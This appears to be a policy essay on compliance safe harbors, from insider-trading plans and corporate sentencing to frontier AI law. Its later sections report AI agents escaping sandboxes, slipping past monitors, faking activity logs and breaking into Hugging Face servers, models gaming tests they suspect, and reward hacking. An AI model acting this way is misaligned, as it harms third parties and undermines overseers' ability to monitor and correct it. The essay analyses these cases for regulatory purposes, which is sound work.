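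*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) looked for signs of abuse in sales that executives had reported to the SEC between January 2016 and May 2020. The data covered 20,595 plans, 10,123 executives and sales worth $105.3 billion, according to Vega Economics (2021). The paper identified three warning signs: a short delay before the first trade, a plan for a single trade, and a first trade before the company announced earnings for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan. Knowledge at Wharton reports that executives had traded under 38 percent of plans before that announcement.

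Larcker and colleagues concluded that some executives had used the plans for large, opportunistic sales that undermined the rule's purpose. As Cooley PubCo (2021) notes, the study's main limit is that it could not establish whether any particular executive had traded on inside information. Luck would explain some of the avoided losses, but not why unusually well-timed sales would cluster in plans with the same few features.

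*When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?* (Fich, Parrino and Tran, 2023) found that chief executives also appeared to benefit from inside information in subtler ways, by canceling plans selectively or by using limit orders, which sell shares only at or above a set price. They could also influence the share price through their discretion over financial reports and business decisions. The opportunism was greater when a sale involved more of the executive's wealth in the company.

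The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022, after share sales by executives at vaccine makers drew attention to it. Directors and officers now have to wait at least 90 days before trading under a new plan, and up to 120 days if the company has not yet reported its results for the quarter. Other employees and investors have to wait 30 days, according to NASPP, an association for people who manage employee share plans. NASPP adds that the SEC restricts overlapping plans and allows only one single-trade plan in any 12 months. Executives can still cancel their plans, but companies must disclose when directors and officers adopt or cancel them.

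The penalties for insider trading already included prison, which made the defense valuable. The defense protected some of the trading that the law was meant to stop. The SEC took about two decades to close the most obvious gaps, even though executives were already filing data that showed warning signs.

### Corporate crime

Federal sentencing guidelines have rewarded companies for compliance programs since 1991. A judge sets a base fine from the seriousness of the crime and multiplies it according to a culpability score. An effective program to prevent and detect crime takes three points off that score. For a company with a base fine of $10 million and a score of five, the recommended fine falls from between $10 million and $20 million to between $4 million and $8 million. The company is still guilty, so the guidelines reduce its penalty rather than giving it a safe harbor.

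Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and only 11 received credit for an effective compliance program, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a U.S. Sentencing Commission report (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). None of the 11 had reported its own crime, and seven also received a higher culpability score because managers had taken part in the crime or tolerated it. Almost 90 percent of the 4,946 organizations had no compliance program.

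The commission suggests that the lack of a program may contribute to prosecution. That could be because programs prevent crime, but it could also be because prosecutors spare companies that have them. Since 1999, the Justice Department has told prosecutors to consider a company's program when deciding whether to bring charges, and they may defer a prosecution because of it. About 70 percent of the organizations also had fewer than 50 employees, and many small companies would have no formal program whether or not they broke the law. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many law-abiding companies of the same size have programs.

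The median fine was $100,000, although a few very large fines raised the average to more than $9 million. A large company would save far less from a reduction in a $100,000 fine than it would spend on a serious compliance program. Avoiding prosecution altogether is worth much more, but prosecutors decide that case by case, and outsiders see little of their reasoning.

Arlen (2012) argues in *Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the government should give companies leniency in return for detecting crime, reporting it and helping to convict the employees responsible, because these steps deter crime. In Sentencing Commission data, only 1.5 percent of organizations sentenced under the fine guidelines earned the largest reduction, which is given for reporting a crime before any government investigation and then cooperating fully.

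Krawiec objects more fundamentally that the outward signs of an effective compliance program are easy to copy, and that courts find it hard to judge afterwards whether a program worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy protection with a code of ethics, a hotline and some training. Honest companies then have to buy the same things, because they would look careless without them. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to obey the law, but she criticizes the legal system for rewarding programs without evidence that they reduce violations.

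She found only three large studies of programs like those the guidelines recommend, and none showed that the programs deterred violations. The earliest, by M. Cash Mathews, examined enforcement actions against 485 corporations from 1973 to 1980 and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. A later study by Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers found that programs had no effect on workplace safety violations overall. But companies with more elements of the recommended program had more willful and repeated violations, which led the researchers to suspect that some were using their programs as cover.

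These results are weaker than they look. The Mathews data predate the guidelines by more than a decade. In the workplace safety study, companies may have adopted programs because their violations had gotten them in trouble with regulators. Both studies also count violations that an agency detected, and a good program may expose more violations.

Later reviews are somewhat more favorable to compliance programs. *Compliance Management Systems* (Coglianese and Nash, 2021) reviewed research on the environment, workplace safety, finance and other fields. It found that companies with certain types of compliance system had fewer violations, but that the effects were "rather modest" and that managers' attitudes and company culture also mattered. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. Among strategies used alone, only regulatory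 policy, a category separate from laws and punishments, significantly deterred companies, and the results varied by type of study.

Some evidence also suggests that compliance programs reduce punishment, as Krawiec assumed. Huang found in the Sentencing Commission's data that companies with programs had fewer convictions per case and shorter probation. Their fines were lower only during the Biden administration, and on other measures the benefit disappeared or reversed. Fewer convictions could also mean that these companies had committed fewer crimes.

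Krawiec was right that the law had moved ahead of the evidence, but the later reviews count against her stronger suggestion that compliance programs are largely for show. A modest average effect justifies a modest reward but not a complete defense, because a court can't tell whether a particular company's program worked. The Sentencing Commission strengthened its criteria in 2004 by requiring training for senior managers and a culture that encourages obedience to the law. Such a culture is harder for a company to fake than a hotline, but it is also harder for a judge to assess.

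### Patterns across the five fields

| Field | Was the conduct linked to the harm? | Could outsiders observe it? | Was the penalty large? | Was the rule updated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data security (Ohio) | Fairly closely, for common attacks | Mostly only after a lawsuit began | Uncertain damages | Yes, within a year of each new framework |
| Medicine | Closely, but for few of the disputes | Yes, in medical records | Large awards, mostly paid by insurers | Only if the state adopted revised guidelines |
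| Employment | Weakly, or unproven | The policy, but not how managers applied it | Varied | Slowly, by courts |
| Trading plans | Closely, unless executives could cancel | Sales, but few details of plans before 2023 | Yes, including prison | After about 20 years |
| Corporate crime | Modestly | Poorly | Usually not, with a median fine of $100,000 | Yes, notably in 2004 |

People who use a safe harbor tend to exploit the discretion it leaves them. This is clearest for trading plans, where the defense was valuable and executives knew more than anyone who might check on them. An AI developer is in a similar position. If a law rewards it for running a volunteer trial but lets it stop early, it can abandon trials that are going badly and report the one that went well. Lawmakers could fairly easily copy the SEC's remedy by requiring developers to register each trial in advance and disclose every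 one they cancel.

Another recurring problem is that evidence of procedures is easier to collect than evidence of results. Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie point out in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that companies record training sessions and spending on safety equipment more reliably than their own violations. Managers may also tidy a workplace before an inspector visits. Independent measurement can correct this, as the Gujarat audit experiment showed, but only if someone knows what to measure.

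The evidence is weaker on how large a penalty has to be for a defense to work. The fields differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of penalty size, and most of the studies did not compare penalties of different sizes. The research on self-reporting to the EPA found more reports after recent enforcement, which gives some support to the view that a defense works better when companies fear the penalty they would otherwise face.

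### Where the outcome cannot be counted

These lessons about incentives should carry over to catastrophic AI risk, because a developer's reasons to do the minimum do not depend on how often disasters happen. The estimates of how much compliance programs help are less useful, because they come mostly from violations common enough to count, such as missing guardrails or late reports. A routine that prevents many small faults may do nothing to prevent a rare and unfamiliar one.

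The bigger difference is that lawmakers would find it harder to discover that a safe harbor for AI developers had failed. Larcker and colleagues could compare tens of thousands of sales with what happened to the share price afterwards. Suppose that an AI safe harbor halved the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 releases to 1 in 2,000. A researcher would need about 47,000 releases with the safe harbor and another 47,000 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test. Frontier developers will not release that many models in the lifetime of any statute.

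A long period without disasters would not settle the matter either. Coglianese similarly observes in *Building Better Compliance* that a year without enforcement actions is consistent with both perfect compliance and widespread violations.

Lawmakers could count less serious events, such as models escaping a test environment or helping with small crimes. These are more frequent, but they are a useful guide only if the same weaknesses also cause catastrophes. Developers also discover many of these events first, so reports might fall because developers disclose fewer of them.

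The SEC could tolerate a flawed rule for 20 years because each abuse was limited, and the accumulated data eventually revealed the pattern. A legislature that waited for comparable proof about frontier AI might get it from a catastrophe. It would be safer to make the protection expire after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless an independent body finds its conditions adequate for current models. Ohio's one-year deadline is a simpler version, but it works only if someone revises the underlying framework.

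## Whether proof of compliance tracks danger in frontier AI

An independent body deciding whether a safe harbor's conditions are still adequate would want to know whether developers that meet them have safer models. Nobody has shown that they do in frontier AI. The available evidence is ratings of developers' safety protocols, the results of the tests those protocols require, and a few incidents in which a developer's precautions failed.

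### What ratings of protocols measure

In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the protocols of 12 companies. They used 65 criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries, covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

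These scores measure documents, so a company could raise its score in a few days by rewriting its protocol, without making its models any less dangerous. But the scores do show how little a published protocol guarantees. A law that protected every developer with a protocol would have protected all 12 companies, including the one that scored 8 percent.

It is harder to measure whether companies do what they promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had published nothing about its security.

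A year after OpenAI ranked first, its agents broke into another company's servers. One incident doesn't discredit the ranking, which also covered matters such as labeling AI-generated content. But a judge who relied on OpenAI's score in June 2026 would not have learned from it that the company's agents had already escaped some of its controls.

Outside experts grade leading developers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which also tracks changes in the developers' promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the most recent index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines.

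### Changes on the eve of a release

Developers have sometimes changed their safety policies just before releasing a model. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that its third level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that level of security. On April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new Preparedness Framework that dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks and allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

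The timing doesn't prove that either company changed its rules to get a model out. Companies often learn what a safeguard requires only when they build it. But under a compliance defense, a late change could protect a developer whatever the developer's motive. Lawmakers could prevent this by judging each release against the protocol in force 90 days earlier, much as the SEC makes executives wait before trading under a new plan.

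### When a model suspects a test

Even when a developer faithfully follows a specific protocol, the protocol's reliability depends on its tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of testing, good results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute on December 2, gives evidence that models often suspect they are being tested. The institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release. In one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, in 96 percent of runs. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

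The figure shows that the institute could rarely observe this model when it was not considering whether it was being tested. It does not show that the model believed it was being tested, or that it would have behaved worse if it had not considered the possibility. It also does not show how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work, which matters because a model that always suspected a test would have no reason to behave differently in real use.

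How well test results reflect danger depends heavily on these unknowns. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 percent of runs when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96 percent of test runs, it will do harm in only 0.04 percent of them, and there is a 67 percent chance that 1,000 test runs will reveal nothing. If it is suspicious in only 10 percent of customers' tasks, it will do harm in 0.9 percent of them. A developer could then truthfully certify a clean result for a model that does harm more than 20 times as often in use as in testing. But if suspicion doesn't affect the model's behavior, the test results are accurate, even with the same 96 percent rate of suspicion.

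Anthropic has published a more informative measure. For each transcript in its automated audits, an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge then scores how much awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold on this score, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The choice could have been harmless, such as telling the user that the task looked like a test. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

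Whether proof of compliance tracks danger can depend on how developers treat bad test runs. In a UK AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to count such conduct as important evidence of a fault even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. A developer seeking a safe harbor would be tempted to dismiss the bad runs because the model believed nobody could get hurt.

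Newer models have behaved better in such tests, but Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A court could not tell which explanation is right from a certificate of good results.

Outside testing does not always happen. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

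### The same monitoring, less protection

A protocol may also promise that the developer will monitor its models. The UK institute's report suggests that such monitoring is becoming less reliable. In one experiment, models tried to escape a simulated test environment while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The institute tested a version of the model without the usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

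Reading a model's reasoning helps less if the model needs to write less of it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But a developer could run the same monitor on two successive models and have identical records for both, even though it would catch much less of what the second model did.

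### How OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack shows that a developer's procedures can look good while its models are out of control. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no uncontrolled route to the internet, where they could obtain software packages from an internal server. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds details about OpenAI's own systems.

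| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for one another on the package server, and in some cases reached the internet | An internal team noticed some of this |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, shut the server down, restricted access and resumed testing |
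| July 8–13 | Created a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems | Detected suspicious activity, contacted Hugging Face and disclosed the attack |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board, 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI reports that it connected the suspicious activity to the attack on July 20 and informed Hugging Face. But according to California's complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

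OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their tools did not work.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later said the act is not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

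All but one of the act's reporting categories require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the exception. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

KQED reports that the act expressly excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less sure, and their argument is stronger, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception of its own staff. When they wrote in July, it was also unclear whether the agents had hidden their actions, but the later finding that agents faked logs makes deception easier to prove. The greatest obstacle to requiring a report is that the event must have increased catastrophic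 risk, and the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries. On that reading, a developer has to know how dangerous an event was before it has to report it, even though reports are meant to help the state find that out.

State Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. But it too required the event to increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument.

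### What a compliance defense would have done

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California seeks an injunction, the surrender of profits from the practices it calls risky, and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each time counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts could reach a much larger sum by counting misleading statements to the public separately, but the injunction and the surrender of profits probably matter more than the penalties.

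If state law had protected any developer that tested its models in an isolated environment, monitored its network and responded to alerts, OpenAI could have produced excellent evidence of compliance on July 7. It had a sandbox and a monitoring tool that had worked. Its staff had investigated two alerts, shut down the compromised server the day they discovered the intrusion, and reported the security flaw to the server's supplier. The agents reached the internet again the next day. A safe harbor based on these procedures might have ended the state's case, or at least turned it into a dispute over whether the response to the June alert was adequate.

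Under a safe harbor for following a published protocol, the court would have spent its time on what OpenAI's protocol meant instead of on whether it was safe to resume hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI answered that its special safeguards applied only to models able to work independently for long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated for days, which would seem to meet that condition, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general might therefore have shown that OpenAI broke its protocol.

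An exception for known danger could have removed the protection, depending on whose knowledge counted. An internal team saw warning signs in May, and on-call staff saw more in June. But according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how significant the agents' communication was.

If only executives' knowledge counted, OpenAI would probably have kept its protection. If a specific warning to any employee were enough, it would have lost protection by June 27 unless it acted quickly, and the on-call staff would have had a strong reason to stop the test.

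A compliance defense could still have helped the state obtain evidence. If OpenAI had to prove an affirmative defense, it would have had to produce its internal records or lose the defense. Outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only 18 days of activity, and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Stanciuc reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

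### Is current practice compliance theater?

Developers' protocols have sometimes changed what developers did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could seriously help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But it could not rule this out, so it added the stronger safeguards that its policy required for such a model, including filters that block dangerous answers. Eight days before the release, however, it had narrowed its security promise for the model. In July 2025, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence, and activated the corresponding safeguards.

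The clearest case of a company holding a model back came after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026) and delayed the release. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

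These cases are good evidence that protocols are not only for show, since filters annoy legitimate users and a delay costs money. They are weaker evidence that protocols reliably control danger. The companies announced the cases themselves, and are unlikely to have publicized a threshold they had ignored. OpenAI also paused work on Astra while state officials and the press were examining the attack, so its framework may not be the only reason for the pause.

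Defenders of compliance evidence also have a good argument that, without an agreed measure of danger, a court that ignores a developer's procedures has to judge the developer's decisions after something has gone wrong, when the warning signs look obvious. The June alert concerned suspicious network activity during a hacking test, where some suspicious activity was to be expected. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing, which shows that the problem was not peculiar to OpenAI but does not rule out carelessness across the industry.

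Hindsight is less of a problem if the developer has committed in advance to a specific response. A protocol could require staff to stop any test or training run in which an agent gets unauthorized internet access, and to keep it stopped until someone outside the team has approved a fix. A court could check compliance with that rule without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to stop the runs in which its staff saw unauthorized internet access in May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.
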